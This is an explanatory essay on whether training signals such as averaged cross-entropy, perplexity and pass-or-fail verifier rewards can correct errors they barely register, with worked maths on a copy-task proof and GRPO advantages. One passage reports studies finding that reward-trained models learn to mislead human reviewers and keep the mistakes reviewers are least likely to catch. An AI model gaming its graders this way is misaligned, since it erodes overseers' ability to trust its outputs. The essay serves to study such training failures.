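# Does a training signal that fails to reveal an error also fail to correct it?

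## How a training signal turns a mistake into a change in the model

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers, and training changes those weights in small steps. The direction of each step is determined by a training signal, which is a number or text based on the model's output. The signal can be a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted some existing text, a reward from a program that checks answers, or a grade or comment from a person or another model.

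Any such signal condenses a long output into very little information, and small mistakes can be lost. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* gathered 147 sets of comments from ten physicians on AI-written summaries of patients' charts. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" instead of "moderate". This one-word error could lead a physician to the wrong treatment. It is an example of a decisive error, a mistake, often in one token or step, that makes the whole output wrong or useless. The token on which correctness depends is a decisive token, which some papers call a "key token" or "critical token". It is an open question whether training can remove decisive errors that barely change the signal or don't change it at all.

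### Predicting the next token

Most of a model's training uses text that already exists. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the words "The quick brown fox". Training should make "jumps" the most probable next token. The cross-entropy loss for that position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, and "right" means only that the token comes next in the training text. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

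To lower the loss, the training program needs its gradient: for every weight, how much and in which direction a small change would alter the loss. The calculation starts from the logits, the raw scores that the model computes before it turns them into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, its probability is $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. The loss for the right token $g$ is therefore

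$$\ell = -\log p_g = -z_g + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}.$$

When we differentiate with respect to $z_v$, the first term contributes −1 if $v$ is the right token and 0 otherwise, and the second term contributes $p_v$. So the gradient on the right token's logit is that token's predicted probability minus 1, and the gradient on every other logit is the predicted probability of its token. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the same result.

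Suppose the training text reads "The patient is not allergic to penicillin", and after "is" the model gives "not" a probability of 0.2, "severely" 0.5 and all other tokens 0.3 combined. The gradient of the loss with respect to the token scores is −0.8 for "not", +0.5 for "severely" and +0.3 in total for the rest. A training step moves against the gradient, so the score of "not" rises and the others fall. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that cross-entropy contains no separate penalty for wrong tokens. They lose probability because the right token gains it and the probabilities must sum to one.

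The usual loss for a text is the average of the losses at all its positions. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, and a lower value means the model gave the text a higher probability. Fine-tuning on example answers, a later stage that teaches a model to respond to requests, uses the same loss but normally leaves out the request's tokens, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Both stages give every token in the average equal weight, so "not" counts exactly as much as "the".

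Averaging can hide an error on a decisive token. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 199 tokens of a 200-token summary have a loss of 0.1 each, and the remaining token is a crucial "not". If the model gives "not" a probability of 0.9, the average loss is 0.100 and the perplexity is 1.105. If it gives "not" a probability of 0.01, and so would almost certainly have written something else, the average loss is 0.123 and the perplexity is 1.130. Someone comparing two models on perplexity could easily dismiss that difference as trivial.

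Averaging divides every token's contribution to the gradient by 200, so their relative sizes stay the same. Before the division, the gradient on the logit of "not" has a magnitude of 0.99, about ten times the 0.095 or so for the correct token at each other position. Whether the badly predicted token outweighs the other 199 combined depends on how much their gradients all affect the same weights, which we can't calculate from one position alone.

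### Scoring whole answers

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers. It samples several for each request, and a verifier (a program, model or person that marks an output as passing or failing) or some other grader scores them. Training then raises the probability of the answers that scored above the rest and lowers the probability of those that scored below. How far an answer's reward lies above or below that of comparable answers is its advantage, $A$. In the outline that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives of these "policy-gradient" methods, the change to the weights $\theta$ follows

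$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ for request $x$. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and in the simplest version the same $A$ multiplies every term. If one wrong word sinks the answer, the update makes the whole answer less likely, including the sentences that were fine.

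A critique is a text that describes what is wrong with an output and, at best, where; a model that writes critiques is called a critic. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, observe that a pass-or-fail reward supplies one bit of information per attempt, whereas a critique can locate the mistake, name the constraint that the answer violates or propose a fix. But a critique has no gradient, so researchers have to decide how to turn it into a change in the weights. In one of the paper's methods, the model revises its answer after reading the critique, and training then makes it more likely to produce a good revision on the first attempt, without the critique.

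### Revealing an error and correcting it

A signal reveals an error if its value differs between an output with the error and the same output without it. Training corrects an error if the error becomes rarer in the model's outputs afterwards. Testing whether a signal reveals an error requires only scoring the two versions of the output, without any training. Testing for correction requires counting the error before and after training. A signal is blind to an error if its value is the same with and without the error. In the 200-token example, the value did change, though only in the second decimal place, so that signal is diluted rather than blind.

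Part of the confusion in this area comes from using the same number as both a loss function and a metric of model quality. Perplexity has become popular in both roles, as Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) note in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. People compare a metric's value across models or across weeks of training. Training with a loss depends instead on its slope, meaning how the value would respond to a small change in each weight, and nobody needs to look at the value itself. A difference too small for a reader to care about can still have a slope that changes the weights.

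A model can improve on a test question without its accuracy changing. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.02 to 0.40 during training while one wrong answer stays at 0.50, a model that always gives its most likely answer gets the question wrong throughout. Its accuracy on that question stays at zero, but the cross-entropy loss on the right answer falls from 3.9 to 0.9. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) used this property of cross-entropy to re-examine benchmark tasks on which small models score no better than chance, and concluded that making small models larger improves them in ways those scores do not show. The choice of metric does not explain every sudden jump in ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internal workings of models, lists studies that also found sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in the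 losses on individual examples.

A network can make progress even while its loss curve is flat. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that small networks learning parity problems (deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of ones) often improve steadily during a long plateau in the loss or error. So a flat curve is rather weak evidence that training has stopped acting on an error.

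An audit can also reveal an error without correcting it. A hospital may audit a model's summaries and find every dropped word, but the audit only measures the errors unless someone uses the results to update the model's weights.

### How an error escapes the signal

Averaging dilutes a mistake's effect on the score whenever one score covers a long output and the decisive part is short. The dilution grows with length. In a summary of 20,000 tokens, the same badly predicted "not" would shift the average loss by about 0.0002. The gradient is usually diluted less than the loss itself, although Veličković and colleagues prove that for some models and very long inputs the gradient shrinks to zero as well.

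A grader can also mark a wrong output as correct. The textbook on reinforcement learning describes outcome reward models, which learn to predict from a worked solution whether its final answer is correct. Their training labels depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step counts as correct throughout. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that language models used as judges tend to give credit to incorrect solutions. A verifier's false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it passes.

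Verifiers also have a false-negative rate, the share of correct outputs that they reject. A checker that compares answers character by character may reject 1/e² − 1/6 because its answer key has the equivalent (6 − e²)/(6e²), an example from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026). A false negative teaches the model to avoid a correct output, though it does not hide an error.

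Finally, the error may never occur in training. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model to compute the parity of strings of up to 16 bits, then tested it on strings of 128 bits. The training data contained no strings that long, so any mistakes the model made on them did not contribute to its loss. The signal may still be good in this case, because cross-entropy would have registered a wrong parity for a long string if one had appeared in training.

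### Four cases

Since revealing and correcting are separate matters, there are four combinations. The examples here are invented.

- The signal reveals the error and training corrects it. A model writes short programs and sometimes forgets a closing bracket. Those programs do not run and score zero, the ones with the bracket score one, and after enough rounds the model rarely forgets it.
- The signal reveals the error and training does not correct it. A model draws up school timetables, and a checker rejects any timetable that puts a teacher in two rooms at once. A timetable without the clash would pass, so the checker reveals the clash. But the model never manages to produce one, every attempt gets the same zero, and there is no better attempt for training to make more likely.
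- The signal does not reveal the error, and training corrects it anyway. People grade a model's recipes for how pleasantly they read and never check the quantities. The same model also trains on arithmetic exercises with an answer key, and its doubled recipes start to come out right.
- The signal does not reveal the error and training does not correct it. A model condenses a patient's notes and drops the "not" from "should not take aspirin". The grader has only the summary, which reads just as smoothly without the word, and gives both versions the same mark. The model goes on dropping it, possibly more often than before.

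The last example is not far-fetched: the physicians in the chart-review study complained of missing information more often than of invented information.

Researchers disagree about what happens to errors that the signal misses. One view is that they persist, because training adjusts the weights according to differences in the signal, and a signal that misses an error is the same whether or not the model makes it. Veličković and colleagues argue for a version of this view for long sequences, where the loss on an input that the model gets wrong can come arbitrarily close to zero.

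Another view is that models improve even on errors nobody scored, because they use the same weights for many tasks, and what they learn where the signal is good carries over to where it is poor. Plesner and colleagues offer related evidence. They conclude that imperfect verification can support effective training in the settings they tested, but note that their artificial noise does not model a verifier's persistent blind spots.

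The remaining view is that such training makes hidden errors more common, because it favours whatever wins approval, including undetected mistakes. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect the surviving mistakes to be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report experiments in which people approved a larger share of a model's wrong answers after it had trained on a reward modelled on human preferences.

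## The case that averaging hides the error from the gradient too

Veličković and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the strongest case that training cannot remove an error that barely changes the loss. Their January 2026 paper is mostly about using perplexity to choose between models, but one corollary concerns training. It states that, on certain long inputs that a model gets wrong, the gradient of the average loss shrinks to zero as the input grows. Their abstract for the ICML machine-learning conference later that year makes the same claims. If the corollary carried over to ordinary training, an error diluted by averaging would be nearly as hard to correct as one that doesn't affect the loss at all. The corollary is correct for the averaged gradient, but it implies much less about training than its wording suggests.

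### The copy task

The paper uses copying as its task because an answer is clearly right or wrong. The model receives a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol, "|", and has to write the same string again. Given 01010|, it should write 01010. An error in any token makes the whole answer wrong.

The argument uses two strings of length $N$ that differ in a single bit. In the paper's experiments, $\alpha_N$ consists of $N$ zeros, and $\beta_N$ is the same string with a one in the last place. A model that answers $\beta_N$ with $N$ zeros gets every bit right except one, and fails the task.

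The model writes by greedy decoding, which means that it always outputs the symbol it considers most probable. Its log-perplexity on a string $b$ is the average cross-entropy loss over the copied bits:

$$L_N(b) = -\frac{\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_N}{N}.$$

Here $q_k$ is the probability that the model, $T$, gives to the correct bit $b_k$ after reading the prompt and the $k-1$ bits it has already written. Ordinary training replaces the model's own bits with the correct ones, which affects the argument at only one position.

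### Why a long prompt can swallow one changed token

The proof rests on a theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most language models. At each position, these networks use attention, a weighted average, to combine information from that position and earlier ones. The theorem requires the model to be "compact", meaning that the vectors representing tokens and positions stay within fixed bounds however long the text gets. Rotary encoding, a widely used way of marking positions, meets this condition, but schemes that sharpen attention in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length do not.

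For such a model, every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ has a corresponding fraction $\delta > 0$ that depends only on the model. If two prompts have the same length, end in the same token and differ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of their positions, the next-token probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$d_H(\alpha,\beta) \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|T(\alpha) - T(\beta)\| \le \varepsilon,$$

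where $T(\alpha)$ stands for the model's next-token probabilities after the prompt $\alpha$, and $d_H$ is the fraction of positions at which the prompts differ.

This is because attention takes an average in which every token has a positive weight, and compactness keeps all the weights between a smallest value $m$ and a largest value $M$. If a fraction $\delta$ of $n$ tokens changes, the changed tokens have a combined weight of at most $\delta n M$, out of a total of at least $nm$. Their share is therefore at most $\delta M/m$, so a small enough $\delta$ makes their influence on the average arbitrarily small.

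Early positions complicate this because they average over few tokens. The third position averages over only three, so a change in the first token can alter it considerably. Pasten and colleagues address this by showing that such positions make up a small fraction of a long prompt. After one layer, the two sequences are still close at nearly all positions, including the last, so the same reasoning applies to every later layer, up to the output. The prompts have to end in the same token because each layer also uses a position's own vector directly, without averaging it.

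The theorem guarantees that $\delta$ exists but not that it is large enough to matter for a prompt of ordinary length. Attention weights are exponentials of scores, so if the scores range over 10 units, $M/m$ is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and a single token can outweigh thousands of others. A model that attends sharply to the right place can therefore react to one changed token in a fairly long text.

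Pasten and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models. They gave several models a sequence of 190 zeros to continue, then changed one symbol at a random position other than the last. None of the models changed its next token in any of 100 trials. This is weak evidence of a mistake, because continuing with a zero is reasonable with or without the change. Their test with Python code gives stronger evidence. They wrote 100 functions in two versions that differed by one token, which caused a syntax error in one version only, and asked five models whether the code would compile. For most pairs, the models gave the same answer to both versions. Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed its answer in 21% of the pairs and phi-4 in none. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family changed their answers more often than smaller ones, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

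### A wrong copy with a low loss

Lemma 3.1 in the paper by Veličković and colleagues uses continuity to derive a result about perplexity. Suppose a model correctly copies every prefix $\alpha_N$ of an infinite string $\alpha$ and always gives the right bit a probability above $1/2 + \varepsilon$. Then, for any tolerance and every large enough $N$, there is a string $\beta_N$ that the model fails to copy, even though its log-perplexity is within that tolerance of the log-perplexity of $\alpha_N$.

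To construct $\beta_N$, take the $\delta$ corresponding to $\varepsilon$, choose $N > 1/\delta$, and flip one bit of $\alpha_N$. The flip changes less than a fraction $\delta$ of the prompt, so the probability of $\alpha_1$ as the first output drops by at most $\varepsilon$. It stays above one half, and greedy decoding outputs $\alpha_1$. The next prompt also differs from the corresponding prompt for $\alpha_N$ in one token and ends in the same token, so the model outputs $\alpha_2$. This continues to the end, so the model outputs $\alpha_N$ instead of the correct $\beta_N$.

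What does the mistake cost? At the unflipped positions the model gives almost the same probabilities as before. At the flipped position the loss may be large, but Veličković and colleagues assume a lower limit on the probabilities, so it cannot exceed some constant $C$. If the probabilities elsewhere differ by at most $\varepsilon'$ and all exceed one half, their logarithms differ by at most $2\varepsilon'$. This gives

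$$|L_N(\beta_N) - L_N(\alpha_N)| \le 2\varepsilon' + \frac{C}{N}.$$

We can choose $\varepsilon'$ as small as we like and then make $N$ large. The paper's bound has a sign error and uses the same $\varepsilon$ for the model's margin and for the closeness of its probabilities. Both problems are easy to fix, as we do here, and the lemma still holds.

Proposition 3.2 uses the model's confidence to bound its log-perplexity. If the model gives every correct bit of $\alpha$ a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, its log-perplexity on $\alpha_N$ is at most $-\log(1-\gamma)$. For long strings, its log-perplexity on the wrongly copied $\beta_N$ is then below $-\log(1-\gamma) + \varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.01$, this bound is barely more than $0.01 + \varepsilon$. If the model copied $\alpha$ with complete certainty, its log-perplexity on the wrongly copied strings would tend to zero as their length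 grows.

People usually sample from a model instead of decoding greedily, and copying a long string correctly then requires very high confidence in each bit. A model that gave each correct bit a probability of 0.95 would copy 1,000 bits correctly with probability $0.95^{1000}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-23}$. Veličković and colleagues show that the probability that the model produces anything other than $\alpha_N$ when it reads $\beta_N$ is at most $N(\gamma + \varepsilon)$. A model confident enough to make this bound small will probably output $\alpha_N$, which is the wrong string. If $N\varepsilon$ is not small, their theory makes no prediction for $\beta_N$.

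They checked these results on two models: a small transformer trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits and tested on strings several times longer, and Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with about four billion weights, prompted to copy strings of up to about 1,000 bits. In both, the difference between the probabilities on the two strings shrank as the strings grew. The probability of continuing the zeros stayed high at most lengths, the probability of writing the final one collapsed, and the two log-perplexities moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisy because it sometimes miscounted and predicted the end of the line or its turn too early.

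These tests support the lemma and the proposition, but they don't test the paper's claim about training. They measured probabilities and perplexities of finished models, and for the small transformer, the long strings lay outside the training data. Testing the claim would require measuring a gradient or training a model on the strings it had failed to copy, and neither test did this.

### The gradient at the flipped bit

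Veličković and colleagues claim in Corollary 3.7 that if the loss on $\alpha_N$ tends to zero as $N$ grows, the gradient of the average loss on the wrongly copied string $\beta_N$ tends to zero too. They conclude that the training signal for $\beta_N$ vanishes, so the model cannot learn both strings together.

Their proof writes the gradient as an average over positions:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^\top J_i.$$

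The vector $p_i$ contains the model's probabilities at position $i$. The vector $y_i$ has a one for the right symbol and zeros for the others, so $p_i - y_i$ is the prediction error. The matrix $J_i$ describes how the logits at that position respond to small changes in the weights. The proof relies on the assumption that the size of $J_i$ is at most some constant $K$. Equation 21 then adds the claim that the prediction error tends to zero at every position because the loss tends to zero.

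That cannot be true at the flipped bit. By construction, the model gives the wrong bit a probability above one half there, so the prediction error at that position has a length of at least 0.7, however long the string is. An average can tend to zero while one of its terms stays large. The paper makes this same point against perplexity, but the proof does not account for it.

The corollary survives if we treat the flipped position $j$ separately. No prediction error can be longer than $\sqrt{2}$, so

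$$\|\nabla_\theta L\| \le \frac{K}{N}\Big(\sqrt{2} + \sum_{i \ne j}\|p_i - y_i\|\Big).$$

The errors at the other positions tend to zero, and so does their average. The remaining term, $\sqrt{2}K/N$, tends to zero only because the average gives the wrong token a weight of $1/N$. The averaged gradient therefore vanishes even though the model still has a large error and a nonvanishing gradient to learn from at that token.

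Three details of the setting do not rescue equation 21. First, when training supplies the correct earlier bits, the position just after the flipped bit follows a different last token in the two strings, so the continuity theorem does not cover it. This adds at most one more bounded term, also divided by $N$. Second, the constant $K$ requires layers that are smooth as well as continuous, which is reasonable to assume for ordinary transformers. Third, a compact model with fixed weights and the usual softmax output can never be completely certain, because its logits stay bounded. For a real model, the bound on the averaged gradient therefore settles at a small remainder above zero.

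The effect of the factor $1/N$ on training depends on whether the training program averages the token losses or sums them. If it sums them, the factor disappears and the wrong token contributes its full gradient. For texts of equal length, summing the losses is the same as averaging them and multiplying the learning rate (the number that sets the size of each training step) by $N$, so it would be odd if the choice between them decided whether a model can learn from an error.

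When texts differ in length, the choice of average matters. If the program averages within each text first, a token in a text of 10,000 tokens gets a hundredth of the weight of a token in a text of 100. If it averages over all tokens in a batch, the set of texts used for one training step, every token gets the same weight. For a batch of a million tokens, the program then divides each token's gradient by a million, however long the texts are.

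The corollary also holds the weights fixed while the strings grow without limit, whereas in training the weights change and the texts stay below some maximum length. Changing the weights changes $\delta$, so the model may become able to tell apart two strings that were previously too close. The corollary therefore doesn't identify any particular string that training can't teach, although the architecture may separately limit what a model can copy.

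### One wrong token among a thousand

A finite example gives a better idea of the sizes involved. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens. The model gives 999 of them a probability of 0.95 each, but gives the decisive token a probability of only 0.01. The losses are 0.0513 for each of the 999 tokens and 4.605 for the decisive one, so the mean is

$$\frac{999 \times 0.0513 + 4.605}{1000} \approx 0.0558.$$

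If the model gave the decisive token a probability of 0.95 as well, the mean loss would be 0.0513, only 0.0046 lower. Yet the decisive token accounts for about 8% of the total loss, about 80 times its share of the text.

The decisive token's share of the gradient is smaller than its share of the loss, because the loss grows without limit as the right token's probability falls, while the gradient on that token's logit cannot exceed 1 in size. The gradient's size is 0.99 for the decisive token and 0.05 for each of the others, so the decisive token supplies about 2% of the total of 50.94.

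The share of the weight update that goes towards fixing the error depends on the directions of the gradients as well as their sizes, so it need not be 2%. If all 1,000 gradients pointed the same way, 2% would be about right. If they pointed in unrelated directions, the other 999 would combine to a length of $0.05 \times \sqrt{999}$, or 1.58. The decisive token's gradient, with a length of 0.99, would then supply about 28% of the squared length of the total. If the others cancelled out, the decisive token would determine nearly the whole update. These estimates hold only if the logits at each position respond equally strongly to the weights, which they don't in a real network.

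Gradients are quite likely to cancel over many texts. If the model gives a word a probability of 0.95 at a certain kind of position, and that word does come next 95% of the time, the gradient on its logit is −0.05 in those cases and +0.95 in the remaining 5%. The average is zero, so a well-calibrated prediction undergoes no lasting change. But if "not" comes next 95% of the time at another kind of position and the model gives it a probability of 0.01, the average gradient is −0.94, and it points the same way in batch after batch. Corrections to a systematic error can therefore add up even if the error contributes little to any single step. This works only if the error recurs in the data and the network can distinguish the positions where it occurs from those where "not" would be wrong.

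Measurements from reinforcement learning are also evidence against dilution. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) reports that the size of a token's gradient over all of a model's weights is roughly proportional to one minus the token's probability. By that rule, the decisive token in the example would have a gradient about 20 times as large as each of the others. The paper also finds that low-probability tokens still tend to dominate updates averaged over hundreds of thousands of tokens, at the expense of the others. The setting is different, though, because the model there trains on its own samples and the advantage scales each token's gradient.

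The size of a weight update also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so a gradient 1,000 times smaller produces a step 1,000 times smaller. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If every gradient shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the numerator and denominator both shrink by that factor, so the step stays the same.

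Suppose a weight trained with Adam receives no gradient for a long time and then a single gradient $g$. With the common settings of 0.9 and 0.999 for the two running averages, the numerator of Adam's update is $0.1g$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{0.001g^2}$. The weight moves by about 3.2 times the learning rate, whatever the size of $g$, until $g$ becomes tiny. Adam adds a small constant to the denominator, often $10^{-8}$, so a gradient far smaller than that constant barely moves the weight.

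Adam can undo the shared factor $1/N$, but it cannot single out the decisive token, because it receives each weight's gradient only after the program has averaged over the batch. Most weights serve all tokens, so the decisive token is one of many contributions to their gradients. Weights that few tokens use are a partial exception. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) analyses the output weights that belong to each token in the vocabulary. For a rare token, early in training, their gradient comes mostly from the few positions where that token is the right answer, and the paper's bound on the gradient's size falls as the token gets rarer. Plain gradient descent therefore moves these weights slowly, and Adam's division partly compensates. This would help with a rare drug name. It would help less with "not", which can be decisive but is one of the most common words in English.

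### Choosing between models

The paper that introduced LongPPL, a version of perplexity that counts only key tokens, attributes perplexity's failures on long texts to averaging. Veličković and colleagues agree that averaging does harm, but they also argue that perplexity would mislead even with a single output token, because it mixes up how often a model is right with how sure it is.

They simplify the problem to yes-or-no questions on which a model always has the same confidence. It gives its chosen answer the probability $1-\gamma$ and the other answer $\gamma$, and its choice is right on a fraction $a$ of the questions. The loss is $-\log(1-\gamma)$ when it is right and $-\log\gamma$ when it is wrong, so the log-perplexity is

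$$L(a,\gamma) = -a\log(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\log\gamma.$$

Now suppose a new model is more confident and leaves only $\gamma'$ for the other answer. How accurate must it be to score as well as the old one? We set its log-perplexity equal to the old value $L$,

$$L = -a'\log(1-\gamma') - (1-a')\log\gamma',$$

and solve for $a'$:

$$a' = \frac{L + \log\gamma'}{\log\gamma' - \log(1-\gamma')}.$$

An old model with 80% accuracy and 80% confidence has a log-perplexity of 0.500. A new model with 95% confidence needs 84.7% accuracy to match that. If it reaches only 84%, its log-perplexity is 0.522, which is worse, so someone who selects by perplexity will keep the old model even though it is less accurate. The following table adds other cases.

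| Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.500 |
| 84% | 95% | 0.522 |
| 84% | 84% | 0.440 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.551 |
| 77% | 80% | 0.542 |

The last two rows illustrate what Veličković and colleagues call an "unjustified free lunch". A hesitant but accurate model can lower its perplexity by becoming more confident, even while losing 13 points of accuracy. But as confidence approaches 100%, so does the accuracy needed.

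This example is a good reason not to read perplexity as a measure of accuracy, but it doesn't make perplexity a bad loss function. For a given accuracy, $L$ is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, so perplexity rewards calibration, which is desirable for many purposes. The model with 84% accuracy has the worse perplexity because its confidence is 95%. Lowering its confidence to 84% without changing its answers would easily give it the better perplexity.

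It also has little to do with hidden errors. In the overconfident model, the 16% of answers that are wrong produce 92% of the log-perplexity. Selecting by perplexity rejects this model because confident mistakes count so heavily, but in the copy task a confident mistake barely changes the average loss because so many other tokens are correct.

Veličković and colleagues tested how often perplexity picks the wrong model in practice. They trained their parity model for 5,000 steps, saved a copy every 100 steps, and compared each copy's log-perplexity with its F1 score, a measure of how many answers it got right. A useful metric should fall as the F1 score rises, giving a correlation close to −1. The correlation was −0.94 on new strings of the lengths used in training (up to 16 bits), but 0.31 on strings of 128 bits. The copy that did best on the 128-bit strings had one of the worst perplexities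 there and was among the most confident.

These fifty or so copies all come from one training run and resemble their neighbours, so the 0.31 is rather weak evidence that worse perplexity goes with better answers. It is much clearer that the strong relation on short strings did not hold on long ones. The result applies only to model selection, since the long strings were never part of the loss.

Perplexity can fail more badly when people use it to grade a model's writing by how predictable the text is to another model, because predictable text need not be correct or even make sense. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) built four simple text generators that needed no training and were designed to produce incoherent text. These generators matched or beat the scores of trained models on two standard collections of text.

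### When a few tokens dominate the mean

Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) make a very different complaint in *When Mean CE Fails*. They argue that a few badly predicted tokens can influence mean cross-entropy too much, and that the median loss over tokens often tracks a model's quality better.

One experiment used 120 made-up facts about things like fictional places, with 30 differently worded questions about each. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, was fine-tuned on 20 of the questions for each fact and tested on the other ten. Between the fourth and twelfth passes through the data, the mean loss on the test questions rose by 60%, from 0.216 to 0.346, while accuracy fell by only about three percentage points. The median loss was close to zero by then, and the rise in the mean came from a small group of answers to which the model gave less and less probability. Over the twelve passes, the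 failure rate had a correlation of 0.84 with the median loss and 0.27 with the mean.

Many of the worst cases were fill-in-the-blank questions, such as "Complete: Above Nimbusglade floats ____", where the model wrote a question mark instead of "Skyhold". It could answer the same questions when they were reworded. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the format rather than to lost knowledge, which seems fair. But a user who got the question mark would still have no answer, and that failure showed up in the mean but not in the median.

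The mean was also better for choosing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) in this experiment. Mean loss was lowest at the fourth pass, which had the highest accuracy, at 87.7%. Median loss was lowest at the twelfth, where accuracy was 84.8%. The median followed the overall trend in the failure rate more closely, but it kept falling slowly towards zero after the model had started to get slightly worse.

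Their other experiment gives the median stronger support. They trained a model with 34 million weights on simple children's stories, then used it as the teacher for students of the same size. Each student learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. Some students saw all the probabilities, while others saw only those of the most probable tokens, rescaled to add up to one. Claude Sonnet 4 graded 200 story continuations from each model from 1 to 5.

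| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 5 tokens | 1.708 | 0.525 | 2.06 |

The student trained on only the top five tokens had the worst mean loss and the best grade. Its grade was statistically significantly better than that of the student trained on all tokens, but not than the teacher's. Across 15 checkpoints of the teacher and its students, the rank correlation with grade was only −0.19 for mean loss, compared with −0.91 for median loss. Across 18 checkpoints that Guo and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, with different sizes and learning rates, mean loss correlated with grade as strongly as median loss did, at −0.98.

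The top-five student's target gave every token outside the teacher's top five a probability of zero, so training pushed those tokens down even where one of them was correct. This student had a loss above 10, which corresponds to a probability below 0.00005, on 2.9% of test tokens, compared with 0.6% for the student trained on the teacher's full distribution. Those 2.9% account for at least 17% of the top-five student's mean loss. They apparently did not lower the grades its stories received, but in a medical summary, one of those tokens could be part of an improbable but correct drug name.

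Guo and colleagues recommend reporting both measures alongside the 95th percentile of the token losses, and looking more closely when they disagree. The median makes sense when the typical token matters most, as it seems to for the fluency of a story. They keep the mean for when the probabilities themselves or the prediction of rare tokens matter. The median is a poor choice for decisive errors. In the 1,000-token example, it is 0.0513 whether the model gives the decisive token a probability of 0.01 or 0.95, while the mean changes only slightly.

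How much a wrong token contributes to the mean loss depends largely on how well the model predicts the other tokens. In the 1,000-token example, the other tokens had a loss of 0.0513 each, and the decisive token accounted for 8% of the total. If the others instead had a loss of 0.0001 each, about the median that Guo and colleagues measured in the fact-learning experiment, the mean would be only 0.0047. That would suggest an excellent model, but the decisive token would now account for 98% of the total loss. Its share of the summed gradient sizes on the right tokens' logits would rise from 2% to 91%.

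Corollary 3.7 covers the extreme case. It assumes that the model predicts the rest of the text almost perfectly, so the other tokens contribute almost no gradient. The averaged gradient on that text is very small, but nearly all of it may come from the wrong token. Gradients from other texts in the batch can still outweigh it, and with plain gradient descent the step may be too small to matter.

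## The case that a reward cannot correct what it does not distinguish

Cross-entropy compares each token with a right answer before averaging, so a wrong token still contributes its own term to the gradient, however small its weight. Reinforcement learning with a final-answer checker has no such terms. The checker gives one number to the whole answer, so when a sound answer and a flawed one get the same number, the reward contains no information about how they differ. Summing instead of averaging, or changing the optimiser, cannot recover that information.

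### Equal rewards, zero advantage

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a standard algorithm for this kind of training. For each question $x$, the model samples a group of $G$ answers, and the checker gives answer $y_i$ a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A reward of 1 means little on its own, because on an easy question nearly every answer earns it. GRPO therefore compares each reward with the rest of the group:

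$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's mean reward, and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ puts easy and hard questions on a similar scale. In the first update after sampling, before the algorithm's limits on large changes come into play, the rewards push the weights in the direction

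$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{A_i}{G\,|y_i|}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so every token of an answer still gets the same factor.

Suppose every answer in the group gets the same reward. The mean equals that reward, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the fraction becomes 0/0. *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) shows the usual remedy, a small constant in the denominator, while other implementations set the advantage to zero. Either way, $g$ is zero, whatever the answers contain.

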